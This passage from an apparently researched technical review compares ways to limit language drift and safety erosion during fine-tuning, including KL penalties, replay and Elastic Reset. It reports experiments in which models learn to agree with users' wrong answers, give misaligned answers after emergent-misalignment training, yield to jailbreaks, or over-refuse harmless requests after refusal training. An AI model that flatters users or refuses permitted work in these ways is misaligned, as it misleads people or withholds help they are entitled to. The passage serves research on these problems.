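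Training a model to keep a behavior on some subjects also doesn't always preserve it on others. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. Every answer that users proposed in the training data was correct, and the model learned to agree with wrong answers too. The researchers tried to prevent this with examples that corrected users on other subjects, such as capital cities. Only corrections about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers to those problems.

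For refusal training, this suggests using ordinary conversation as well as harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" The same applies to RL, because the usual KL penalty covers only the prompts in training. If those are all harmful requests, a developer has to add harmless ones to protect the rest of the model's language.

### Replay of stored data

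Replay mixes old training material with the new:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}}.$$

In the translation game, for example, agent A could keep practising on the original translations of talks while it learned from the German reward. Lu and colleagues compared their own method with replay. They point out that replay depends on the quality of the stored data, which may be noisy, small or only loosely related to the new task. In a simpler game, the replay agent's language became unstable late in training, and they suspect it had overfitted a small stored dataset.

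If the old and new losses are averages over their examples, a share $s$ of old examples in the mixture is equivalent to

$$\lambda = \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

A mixture with 10% old data gives the old loss one-ninth of the weight of the new one.

Azarbal and colleagues studied which old examples are most useful in an artificial task unrelated to safety. They taught a Gemma model to choose a colour from the position of a point and a trigger word. Then they changed the correct colours for words about positive emotions, such as "happy". The model learned the change, but its accuracy on every other category fell to zero.

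Adding old examples with one trigger word from another category mostly taught the model only that word. With five words, the benefit began to spread to other categories. Random strings of letters were easy to restore, while words for negative emotions, such as "sad", were the hardest. If this holds for refusal training, the harmless prompts most similar to harmful ones will be the hardest to protect and will need the most replay.

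The replayed answers can also damage the language they are supposed to protect. Kaczér and colleagues looked for ordinary examples that their aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, expecting these to counteract misalignment best. Many of the top-ranked examples were refusals, and training on them made the model's answers to general questions less coherent. The researchers therefore removed answers with words such as "sorry" near the beginning. The model was also learning harmful material, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the refusals, but it is a reason to avoid using a dataset full of them to protect language.

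### Replay of stored probabilities

A stored text records only one of the things the earlier model might have written. Suppose the reference model would continue "To stop the program," with "kill" 60% of the time and "end" 40% of the time. An example that contains "kill" teaches the new model nothing about "end". A developer can preserve both by saving the reference model's probabilities and adding

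$$L_{\text{old}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old texts}}\left[D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\right],$$

where the divergence covers the possible next tokens at each position.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, saving the full probabilities for 1,000 replies of 200 tokens each would mean storing 20 billion numbers. To save space, a developer can store only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, or keep the reference model and recalculate the full probabilities. The second option is the same as a KL term in SFT with the reference model as the first argument, so replay and KL penalties overlap.

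### Replay of generated data

Developers rarely publish their safety training data, so anyone who fine-tunes a released model usually can't replay it. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) have the model generate substitute data. They study safety erosion caused by later training on harmless tasks such as mathematics.

1. The model writes requests on safety-related topics.
2. The researchers discard requests that are duplicates, off topic, or unusually predictable or unpredictable.
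3. The model answers the remaining requests.
4. A separate safety model finds unsafe answers, which the researchers replace with safe ones.
5. They mix the results into the new training data, normally as 10% of the examples.

Without step 4, this would closely resemble a KL penalty. For replies drawn from the reference model,

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\ln \pi(y \mid x)\right] = D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) + H(\pi_0),$$

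where $H(\pi_0)$ measures how varied the reference model's replies are and doesn't change during training. Training on many of its replies therefore reduces the same divergence as storing its probabilities would, but with the added noise of sampling.

The rewritten answers account for most of the improvement in one of the two models Fang and colleagues examined in detail. The table gives the average share of harmful answers after training on five tasks.

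| Data mixed into later training | OLMo 2, harmful answers (%) | Llama 3, harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 |
| Generated data without filtering or rewriting | 0.55 | 5.91 |
| Filtered, with unsafe answers removed | 0.55 | 4.99 |
| Filtered, with unsafe answers rewritten | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Simple replay gave nearly the full benefit for OLMo 2 but barely helped Llama 3. Almost all of Llama 3's improvement came from new safety training, which taught the model to refuse requests it had previously answered. These difficult cases usually made up less than 10% of the generated data, but the researchers increased their influence by drawing half of the mixed-in examples from them when they had enough.

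One of the difficult requests was for a vivid description of a murder scene for a crime novel. A model that learns to refuse this may score better on a test of harmful answers but become less useful to novelists. Its accuracy on mathematics or medical questions would not show the loss.

More replay can make a model less safe. When the researchers raised the share of generated data from 10% to 30%, Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one test rose from 0.86% to 8.07%. They suspect the extra data added noise.

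To protect language during safety training, a developer would use the refusals as the new data and replay harmless questions and ordinary answers generated by the original model.

### DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss

Generated replay can protect the meaning of a single word in an image generator. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) teaches a model to draw a particular subject, such as someone's dog, from three to five photographs, each labelled "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little existing meaning. As the model learns, "dog" itself can come to mean that one animal. Ruiz and colleagues call this language drift, a term they take from Lee, Lu and their colleagues. It is semantic drift in how the model interprets text, and neither safety training nor safety erosion causes it.

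To counter it, they first have the original model draw about 1,000 pictures of "a dog". The model then trains on both sets:

$$L = L_{\text{image}}(\text{photographs},\ \text{"a [V] dog"}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{image}}(\text{generated pictures},\ \text{"a dog"}).$$

Here $L_{\text{image}}$ is the ordinary training loss for this kind of generator. Training adds random noise to a picture $v$, and the model has to recover the original from the noisy version and the text $c$:

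$$L_{\text{image}}(v, c) = \mathbb{E}\left[w\, \lVert \hat v(v_{\text{noisy}}, c) - v \rVert^2\right],$$

where $\hat v$ is the model's reconstruction and $w$ depends on the amount of noise. The researchers set $\lambda = 1$, and training took about five minutes on a single processor.

They tested the loss with 15 subjects. A measure of how closely ordinary members of the class resembled the particular subject fell from 0.664 to 0.493, so "dog" kept more of its general meaning. The new pictures of the subject became slightly less faithful, as their similarity score fell from 0.712 to 0.684.

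The loss directly protects only the class word that the developer chooses. If training on one dog also changes how the model draws wolves, pictures of ordinary dogs may do little to prevent it. *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models* (2024) also found that the loss sometimes lowered the quality of pictures of ordinary objects.

Real photographs don't necessarily work better than generated ones. *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance* (2025) replaced the generated pictures with portraits from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and the resulting images had visible faults. The portraits differed too much from the images the model already produced, so training on them changed the model's output instead of preserving it. Similarly, Kaczér and colleagues found that mixing in text answers from another source tended to make a language model less coherent.

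### Seeded iterated learning

Seeded iterated learning also trains a model on generated text, but the text comes from a copy that has already practised the new task. Lu and colleagues developed it for agents that communicate with a partner. Each round has five steps:

1. Copy the current agent, the student, to make a teacher. Copy its partner too.
2. Train the teacher and its partner for a short time on the task reward.
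3. Have the teacher write messages for many inputs, choosing the likeliest word each time.
4. Train the student by SFT to imitate those messages, but only briefly.
5. Let the student's partner adapt to the new messages, then start again with the updated student.

The imitation is kept brief because a student with little time to learn should pick up the regular patterns in the teacher's language and miss many of its oddities. This idea comes from research on how human languages change as each generation learns from a limited number of examples.

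Always choosing the teacher's most likely word also removes some drift. If the teacher uses "child" 60% of the time and "punk" 40% of the time in a certain context, every message for that context will contain "child". But if longer practice raises "punk" to 60%, the student will see only "punk", so the teacher's practice can't be too long. In a simple game with 3,125 objects, Lu and colleagues found that intermediate lengths worked best, because the teacher learned too little about the task from very short practice.

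They tested the filter in the same game by having the student imitate the teacher's full probabilities instead of its most likely messages. As they had expected, longer imitation then made the student's language worse, which did not happen when the student imitated the most likely messages. Replaying full probabilities is therefore useful when they come from the original model, but it can pass on drift when they come from a teacher that has already changed.

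In the translation game, a separate language model usually assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the English of the teacher it had just imitated. When the researchers stopped the rounds of imitation and continued with ordinary task training, the English score soon fell sharply while the German score kept improving. These results support the idea that repeated imitation removes drift as it recurs, but they also show that imitation doesn't make an agent permanently resistant to drift.

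The method needs no original data and never compares the student with the original model, so it is vulnerable to consistent changes. If a teacher used "punk" for "child" in every message, a student could learn the substitution quickly because it is regular. Lu and colleagues' measurements fit this limitation, since the student's English became more fluent than the original agent's but matched the photographs no better than before.

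### Distances between features and weights

A preservation loss can also compare what happens inside the two models. Each layer of a network turns a token into a list of numbers, its features, and passes them to the next layer. Kaczér and colleagues describe a loss called LDIFS that penalises the distance between the old and new features:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, \lVert h_\theta - h_{\theta_0} \rVert^2,$$

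where $h_\theta$ contains the trained model's features for every token in a text and $h_{\theta_0}$ contains the original model's. They used every fifth layer to save memory. Azarbal and colleagues used a similar penalty at every hidden layer, but calculated it on separate examples of good behaviour.

Safe-CLIP's preservation loss works this way too. Such a loss can be too strict, because it penalises a shift in all the features together even if the later layers adjust and the model's output doesn't change. It can also be too loose, because a small change in an important direction adds little to the loss but might alter the output a great deal. The terms Yousaf and colleagues added in SAGE avoid the first problem because they allow all the embeddings to move together.

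Gradient projection, which Azarbal and colleagues also tested, adjusts each update instead of adding a penalty. If $g$ is the gradient for the new task and $a$ is the gradient on data the developer wants to protect, training uses

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot a}{a \cdot a}\, a.$$

Gradient projection removes the part of the update that would immediately change the loss on the protected data. Small effects can still build up over many updates.

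A weight penalty holds the network's weights near their earlier values. The best-known example is elastic weight consolidation, which Fang and colleagues list among the ways to limit safety erosion. Its general form is

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2,$$

where $\theta_{0,i}$ is the earlier value of weight $i$ and $F_i$ measures its importance. If one weight is 100 times as important as another, moving it by the same amount costs 100 times as much. A common measure of importance is how sharply the probabilities of old texts respond to a change in the weight, squared and averaged over those texts.

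A penalty on weight changes can roughly substitute for a KL penalty if it is scaled by each weight's importance. For small changes, and ignoring how weights interact, half the sum of $F_i(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$ approximates the KL divergence on the old texts, where $F_i$ is the importance of weight $i$ and $\theta_{0,i}$ is its original value. This takes less compute because training no longer has to run the reference model, but the approximation becomes less reliable as the weights move further. It also depends on the texts used to measure importance. If these contain no software questions, a weight needed to interpret "kill" in that context may get a low importance score.

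### Costs and gaps

| Remedy | What it holds near the earlier model | What can still change | Data needed | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty in RL | Probabilities of replies to training prompts | Replies to other prompts, and replies with a large enough reward | None beyond the training prompts | Running the reference model on every output |
| KL term in SFT | Next-token probabilities on chosen texts | Language unlike those texts | Texts the developer wants to protect | Running both models on those texts |
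| Elastic Reset | Weights, but only at each reset | Anything between resets | None | Storing a moving average and the original weights |
| Replay of stored data | Probability of the stored texts | Subjects and wording absent from them | Original training data | Training on the extra examples |
| Replay of stored probabilities | All the likely next tokens in the stored texts | Subjects absent from them | Old texts and their probabilities | Storing or recalculating the probabilities |
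| Generated replay, including DreamBooth | Typical outputs for chosen prompts | Subjects missing from those prompts | Prompts, which the model may write itself | Generating, filtering and training on the data |
| Seeded iterated learning | Nothing directly | Any change regular enough for the student to learn | Inputs for the task | Training a teacher and a student in every round |
| Feature distance | Features of chosen texts at chosen layers | Later layers, and features of other texts | Texts, but no correct answers | Running both models and storing their features |
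| Weight penalty | Weights that matter for old texts | Weights that seem unimportant | Old texts, needed only once | Storing two extra numbers per weight |

Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. Kaczér and colleagues point out that switching the adapter off turns the trained model back into the reference model, so developers don't need to keep a second copy in memory.

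Penalties for moving away from an earlier model also preserve that model's mistakes. For example, if Mistral is the reference model, a KL penalty calculated on the "explode with laughter" prompt would make Mistral's misreading of that prompt harder to correct.

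## Which remedy works best when they are compared?

No remedy performed best in every comparison, partly because the comparisons measured different things. Only the translation game tested how well several remedies protect a model's language. Most of the later studies concern safety erosion and measure harmful answers, refusals or general ability.

### Language in the translation game

In 2023, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared four remedies in the translation game. As in the earlier experiments, the reward depended only on the German, not on the English in between. The researchers ran each method five times for 50,000 updates and scored both languages with BLEU.

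| Training | German (the task) | English |
|---|---|---|
| English writer frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Plain RL | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| RL with KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| RL with replay | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| RL with seeded iterated learning | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| RL with Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

After plain RL, the agent scored 6.7 points lower in English than the frozen agent, and adding the KL penalty recovered only 1.2. The penalty compared the agent's output with that of a separate language model that was not given the French text, so it discouraged strange English but not wrong translations. A year earlier, the same group had prevented the drift with a penalty based on the translating agent's own past weights. So the weak result in the table is poor evidence against KL penalties in general.

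Replay, in which the agent keeps training on the translated talks it first learned from, recovered 5.6 points in the English score but lowered the German score by 1 point. It corrected wrong words as well as bad grammar. Seeded iterated learning did worse than plain RL in both languages, as it had in the group's earlier replication, and its English scores varied widely between runs.

Elastic Reset matched the frozen agent in English and scored only 0.3 points lower than plain RL in German. The method kept a running average of the model's weights, which moved 1% of the way towards the current weights after each update. Every 23,000 updates, it replaced the model with this average and restarted the average from the original weights. It also used a KL penalty 50 times weaker than the one in the table.

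After the first reset, the German score dipped slightly and recovered within 5,000 updates. The English score jumped up and did not fall back to its previous low.

It isn't clear why the English recovers. If each update moves the average 1% of the way towards the current weights, the original weights' share of the average halves about every 69 updates, so almost none remains after 23,000. The reset would then mostly smooth out random variation in the latest updates, which fits the group's view that drift comes from noisy optimisation. But restarting the average from the original weights also helped in a later experiment on film reviews, which this calculation doesn't explain.

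The final scores slightly overstate how well Elastic Reset limits drift, because the second reset came at 46,000 updates and left only 4,000 in which the English could drift again. Every learning agent's English also improved at first, probably because the agents were adapting from talks to captions, so an unchanged score could hide a small loss.

### Trade-off curves

The table doesn't show whether the KL penalty or replay is better, since one produced better German and the other better English. The scores also depend on when the researchers stopped training and how strong they made each remedy.

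Noukhovitch and colleagues plotted a trade-off curve for each method, which they call a Pareto frontier graph. The curve shows the best English score the method achieved at each German score it reached during training. A method is clearly better than another if its curve is higher throughout. Elastic Reset had the highest curve at every German score it reached, so its advantage did not depend on when training stopped.

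They found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-2, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A classifier scored the tone from 0 to 1, and they measured drift by the model's perplexity on real reviews.

| Model | Positive tone | Perplexity on real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.489 | 32.45 |
| RL with KL penalty | 0.596 | 33.45 |
| RL with Elastic Reset and a weaker KL penalty | 0.611 | 33.32 |

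The final scores of the two trained models differed by less than their uncertainty. The curves showed a clearer difference between the methods, with Elastic Reset ahead at every level of positive tone. They also showed that a stronger KL penalty gave ordinary RL a better trade-off but slowed its learning, so a short experiment could make a strong penalty look worse than it is. Elastic Reset without a KL penalty did about as well as ordinary RL with its best KL penalty.

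The largest test used LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters, as a chatbot for technical questions, and both methods had the same KL penalty.

| Model | Gain in reward | Perplexity on real answers | Coding problems solved at first try (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0 |
| RL with KL penalty | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8 |
| The same, with Elastic Reset | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0 |

Elastic Reset seems to have protected a general ability, coding, that ordinary RL had damaged. But the coding test has only 164 problems, so the gap is about five problems. Perplexity is also a weak measure of meaning, because a model can predict typical answers well and still misuse a few words in its own answers.

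### Keeping harmful training from spreading

Kaczér and colleagues compared remedies for emergent misalignment, a form of safety erosion. They first published the comparison in 2025 and added several methods for their ICML 2026 paper. They trained a Qwen chat model with 7 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. Then they asked it general questions and had another model judge whether each answer was misaligned or incoherent.

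A good remedy should keep the model's general answers safe while still letting it learn its training material. The harmful answers stand in for any unusual data a customer might want a model to learn. The table gives averages over the four subjects.

| Remedy | Misaligned general answers (%) | Incoherent general answers (%) | Harmful answers on the trained subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
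| KL penalty | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Feature matching | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| 5% ordinary examples, chosen at random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| 5% ordinary examples, selected | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |
| 5% ordinary prompts with the model's own answers | 1.9 | 14.5 | 36.6 |

Inoculation prompting trains the model with a prompt that describes it as an evil assistant. The harmful answers then fit the prompt, so learning them requires less change to how the model behaves without it. The persona-vector method has the same purpose, but it adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal features instead of using words.

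The KL penalty and the persona vector prevented nearly all the general misalignment, but the model also learned much less of the training material. Mixing in ordinary examples avoided this problem. Kaczér and colleagues prefer to mix in examples that their original model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did.

The ranking is not firm, since each figure comes from a single run, and it also changed with model size. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, inoculation prompting cut misaligned answers from 30.3% to 4.5%, as much as the selected examples did.

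Incoherence is the experiment's closest measure of language drift, but a judge might call an answer incoherent for broken English, a contradiction or a change of subject. The results can't show whether any remedy preserved the meanings of words.

### How strong is the penalty?

The KL penalty in that table had a weight of 0.1. Kaczér and colleagues also tried other weights, with very different results.

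| Weight of the KL penalty | Misaligned general answers (%) | Harmful answers on the trained subject (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 36.2 |
| 0.03 | 10.7 | 34.4 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 19.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 2.3 |

The row for 0.1 differs slightly from the previous table because it includes a separate run on legal advice. Someone who tried only 0.01 would conclude that the penalty hardly works, and someone who tried only 1 would conclude that it stops a model from learning.

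Testing several strengths also allows a fairer assessment of SafeLoRA, which filters the weight update to keep changes that resemble the difference between the safety-trained model and its base version. A threshold sets how much it filters. Misaligned answers stayed at 19.2% at the lowest threshold and fell to 1.7% at the highest. But at the highest threshold, harmful answers on the trained subject also fell to 7.6%, which means the model learned less of what it was trained on. At a middle threshold, the model learned about as much as it did with a KL penalty of 0.1, but 10.8% of its general answers were misaligned, compared with 1.7% for the KL penalty. SafeLoRA can prevent misalignment, but it reduces learning more than the KL penalty does.

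Penalty strength may also explain a puzzling result from Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on harmless data with six training objectives, then tested the resulting models with five kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). When the models were trained on school mathematics, the attacks succeeded 11.5% of the time with a KL penalty and 8.5% with plain SFT, averaged over amounts of training from 25,000 tokens upwards.

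The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, a hundredth of the weight that Kaczér and colleagues chose, so it may have had very little effect. The paper's formula also subtracts the KL term from the loss, which would reward divergence, but this is presumably a misprint. The penalty did seem to help on personality questions. After long training, SFT made the model more likely to give narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic answers, but the KL-trained model hardly changed.

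The ORPO objective, which adds a preference for one answer over another to ordinary SFT, had the lowest attack rate on mathematics, at 6.8%. However, Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe replies among the answers ORPO learned to avoid, which gave it safety information that plain SFT did not receive. On engineering, law and cybersecurity, the six objectives had average attack rates between 10.8% and 12.4%, too close together to rank.

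### Which examples does the remedy use?

A remedy can also fail because it protects the model's behaviour on the wrong examples. Azarbal and colleagues compared seven methods while training a Qwen model on bad medical advice. They had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers for protecting the model's behaviour on other subjects.

Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving them more weight improved alignment, but the model then learned less from the medical data. A KL penalty calculated on the same examples gave a much better trade-off, as did direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour aligned answers over misaligned ones.

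Mixing trains the model to reproduce answers that it might not have written itself, whereas the penalty only trains it to keep its own probabilities. Mixing worked better when the researchers used a more varied set of safety examples, so the first result was partly due to the choice of those 300 examples.

Kaczér and colleagues likewise found that the source of the answers mattered. They added randomly chosen examples from an existing dataset, in amounts from 1% to 50% of the harmful training data. With 1% added, 12.1% of general answers were incoherent, compared with 29.6% at 20% and 26.4% at 50%. Adding more answers written by the original model did not have this effect. For protecting language, this favours replaying answers generated by the original model over using an existing dataset, provided that model writes well.

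The choice of examples might also explain the mixed results of feature matching. It had no effect on emergent misalignment when Kaczér and colleagues matched features on the harmful examples the model was learning. Azarbal and colleagues matched features on separate examples of good behaviour and got promising results in their experiment on agreement with users' wrong answers. The two studies also used different layers and models, so the examples may not fully explain the difference. In Azarbal and colleagues' experiment, gradient projection had the best average trade-off, but results varied so much over six runs that its lead is uncertain.

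### Copying the earlier model or teaching refusals?

Remedies that keep a model close to an earlier version work best when that version already behaves well. To ensure good behavior at the start, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, gave Llama 2 safety training with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, sometimes with harmful examples mixed in.

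| Remedy | Harmful answers after harmless data (%) | After 10% harmful data (%) | After 20% harmful data (%) | Mathematics accuracy after harmless data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 24.8 |
| Copying earlier outputs on stored safety prompts | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 22.0 |
| Gradient projection | 0.9 | 16.6 | – | 22.6 |
| Feature matching on the new data | 2.7 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 20.4 |
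| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | – | – | 23.8 |

Dark experience replay worked best. It stores the safety-trained model's raw scores for possible next tokens and trains the new model to match them. Gradient projection worked with harmless data but did poorly when the new examples directly contradicted the safety training. The weight penalty gave little protection after mathematics training.

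Feature matching looked almost as good until the share of harmful data reached 20%. But on each of the paper's three tasks, its rate of harmful answers is the same with 10% harmful data as with none, which could be a copying error. I would not put much weight on its apparent resistance to small amounts of harmful data.

The safer models refused more harmless requests. After training with 10% harmful data, the model that copied earlier outputs refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 3.0% for feature matching and 1.3% with no remedy. Alssum and colleagues did not include the original safety-trained model in this comparison, so copying might have preserved a high refusal rate or introduced one.

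In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) more cleanly separated the effect of copying the original model's outputs from that of training on example answers. They trained chat versions of Mistral and Llama 3 on code, German summaries and science questions, one after the other. Each stage had 5,000 task examples and the same 500 replay examples: 350 harmful prompts with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. They could train on the replay answers by SFT, copy the original model's outputs on them, or do both.

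| Training | Mistral, harmful requests answered (%) | Mistral, harmless requests refused (%) | Llama 3, harmful requests answered (%) | Llama 3, harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tasks | 52.1 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| New tasks, no remedy | 69.6 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 3.5 |
| SFT on replay answers | 1.0 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 24.9 |
| Copying original outputs | 46.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
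| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 10.5 |

The harmless requests in the table come from XSTest. Copying prevented safety erosion in both models, but Mistral had originally answered about half of the harmful requests and mostly continued to do so. The method looked much safer in the experiments by Alssum and colleagues because their original model was much safer.

SFT on the replay answers did more than preserve Mistral's safety behavior; it taught the model to refuse requests it used to answer. Its side effects are therefore evidence about safety training, even though the study is about safety erosion. Mistral's refusals on a harder set of harmless prompts rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. Its scores on the new tasks stayed about the same, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the increase.

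Adding the copying term reduced the side effect. In Llama 3, it cut refusals of XSTest's harmless requests from 24.9% to 10.5%, while answers to harmful requests barely changed. The benefit is less certain in Mistral, where harmful answers also rose from 1.0% to 7.1%. Less refusal training might have given the same result there without the copying term.

The balance of the replay data also mattered. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the combined method on Mistral in two of the task orders, this time with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Refusals on the harder set fell by 11 and 15 points, while harmful answers rose by 6 points in one order and 1 in the other. A developer could easily mistake this effect of the data for an advantage of one remedy over another.

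The most useful finding for language is that copying the original outputs can counteract over-refusal, an unwanted effect of refusal training. But over-refusal usually reflects excessive caution, and the study doesn't show that copying would stop a word from changing its meaning.

### How different is the new task?

A KL penalty has little downside if the original model was already close to doing what the developer wants. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems in which the symbols had new meanings, such as "+" for multiplication and "×" for addition. Ordinary SFT reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three versions with changed symbols, while SFT with the KL penalty reached 0% or 1%. The penalty did no harm on problems with the usual meanings.

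The penalty failed from the customer's point of view, but it prevented language drift by stopping familiar symbols from acquiring new meanings. This is the most direct evidence in these comparisons that a KL penalty can resist semantic change. But the researchers calculated the penalty on the same problems used to teach the new meanings, so the result doesn't show that it would preserve the meanings of words in other conversations.

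The KL penalty did not hinder every unfamiliar task. Before training, the model answered no questions correctly on a Faroese reading test. Accuracy rose to 41.6% with ordinary SFT and 44.6% with the penalty. Although Faroese was new to the model, learning it contradicted little of what the model already knew.

How well a remedy worked also depended on the type of training. When Kaczér and colleagues used RL to teach a smaller Qwen model mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. It reached 87.7% with a KL penalty and 91.3% with 5% ordinary examples. The persona vector reduced accuracy to 38.3%, so a remedy that works well in SFT, as this one did, may be a poor choice for RL.

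Another option is to choose training examples that cause less drift in the first place. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, choose them with two small datasets, one for the skill they want to improve and one for the behaviour they want to preserve. They first work out the best direction in which to change the weights:

$$\Delta\theta \propto -(F + \alpha I)^{-1} g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the new skill, so $-g$ is the direction that improves it fastest. The matrix $F$ measures how sharply the outputs to be preserved respond to each change, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ controls how much caution to apply. Suppose two changes would improve the skill equally, but one has a sensitivity of 25 and the other a sensitivity of 1. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula gives them steps of $1/26$ and $1/2$, so the safer change is 13 times as large. The method then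 selects examples whose combined effect should be close to the direction given by the formula.

Jung and colleagues trained an OLMo 2 model to write code while trying to preserve its answers on a test of stereotypes. They compared their method with replay, in which answers from the test made up 10% or 20% of the training data. Their method gave the largest gain in coding and the smallest KL divergence from the original model on held-out prompts. Adding a KL penalty to two other ways of selecting examples also reduced drift, but usually lowered accuracy.

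The original model is the first argument of this KL divergence, as in Sullivan and Koller's definition of language drift with a reference model in place of human language. The divergence is closer to a measure of language than a test score is. But all the prompts came from the stereotype test, so the result does not show that the model's language was stable on other prompts. The experiment concerns general side effects of fine-tuning, not narrow safety training.

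The benefit depended on how much the new skill overlapped with the behaviour to be preserved. In a medical task, 77% of the candidate examples improved the target partly through changes that also affected the protected answers. Random selection lowered the score on a truthfulness test by 6.9 points and raised medical accuracy by 3.3 points, while the method lowered the truthfulness score by 3.8 points and raised medical accuracy by 1.5 points. In training for emotional-support conversations, the overlap was only 8%, and the protected mathematics scores improved more than with random selection.

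Data selection is likely to help less with narrow refusal training. If a developer's 1,000 refusals are nearly identical, they will all push the model in much the same direction, and there may be no subset that causes less drift. The developer would first need more varied safe replies.

### A fair test for safety fine-tuning

None of these experiments shows which remedy would best protect a model's language while it learns to refuse. A suitable test would start every run from the same model and compare the remedies on the same refusals. It would also include refusal training without a remedy, and harmless but equally repetitive training to identify which effects are specific to safety.

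Each remedy should use the same ordinary prompts. If replay uses 1,000 varied conversations and the KL penalty uses only harmful requests, the difference in their results mostly reflects the choice of prompts. For the same reason, the original model should write the replay answers, and a separate test should cover answers from other sources.

The runs also need the same number of updates on the refusals, because adding replay examples can otherwise displace refusals or lengthen training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado checked for such effects by including the replay examples in a control model's training batches but leaving them out of its loss. This changed average rates of harmful answers by at most 3.3 percentage points, so differences in procedure did not explain their main results. The extra computation for generating answers or running the reference model should count against the remedy.

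Researchers should test every remedy at the same number of settings, from too weak to too strong. They could then compare the models' language at equal levels of safety, for example at the settings where each model answers 2% of harmful requests. Otherwise, a remedy might seem to preserve language only because it kept the model from learning to refuse. They should plot over-refusal as a separate curve, because two models that answer the same share of harmful requests can refuse very different shares of harmless ones.

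The language tests should use prompts that no remedy protected, including some on unrelated subjects. They should include definitions, paraphrases and translations, which can help distinguish a change in meaning from a reluctance to answer. People should judge whether the model's explanations mean what they appear to mean. Running each remedy with several random seeds would show whether the differences between remedies are larger than the differences between runs of the same remedy.

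## Where does the drift occur?

If developers knew where a model's language changes, they could protect that part and train the rest. "Where" can mean five different things, and each needs its own test.

| Place | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Compare the models before and after training on several kinds of prompt |
| Words of a reply | Compare the two models' probabilities at each position |
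| Reasoning or final answer | Have each model answer from the other's reasoning |
| Writing or understanding | Keep the text the same and change the reader |
| Layers or weights | Copy, remove or constrain one part of the network |

Most of the available tests concern safety erosion, so they can show where safe behaviour is lost, which may not be where language drifts.

### Prompts

Refusal training can affect prompts unrelated to refusal. Guo and colleagues gave chat models extra safety training before studying how that training erodes. The larger training set paired each of about 10,000 harmful prompts with a refusal, and the effects of training on it are evidence about safety training itself.

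| Test | Before (%) | After 256 safety examples (%) | After about 10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, school science | 82.2 | 79.7 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1, general knowledge | 68.6 | 66.5 | 63.1 |
| Llama 3.1, yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, school science | 81.7 | 80.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, general knowledge | 74.3 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, yes-or-no reading questions | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.6 |

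Llama's score fell by almost 10 points on school science but did not fall on the reading questions, which require understanding a passage. A general loss of word meaning should have lowered both scores. The experiment did not compare this training with equally repetitive training on a harmless subject, so the science loss may be ordinary forgetting.

The choice of prompts also affects whether a remedy works. For example, feature matching did not reduce emergent misalignment when Kaczér and colleagues calculated it on the harmful training examples.

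### Words of a reply

The KL divergence between two models' replies is a sum over the positions in the reply:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right],$$

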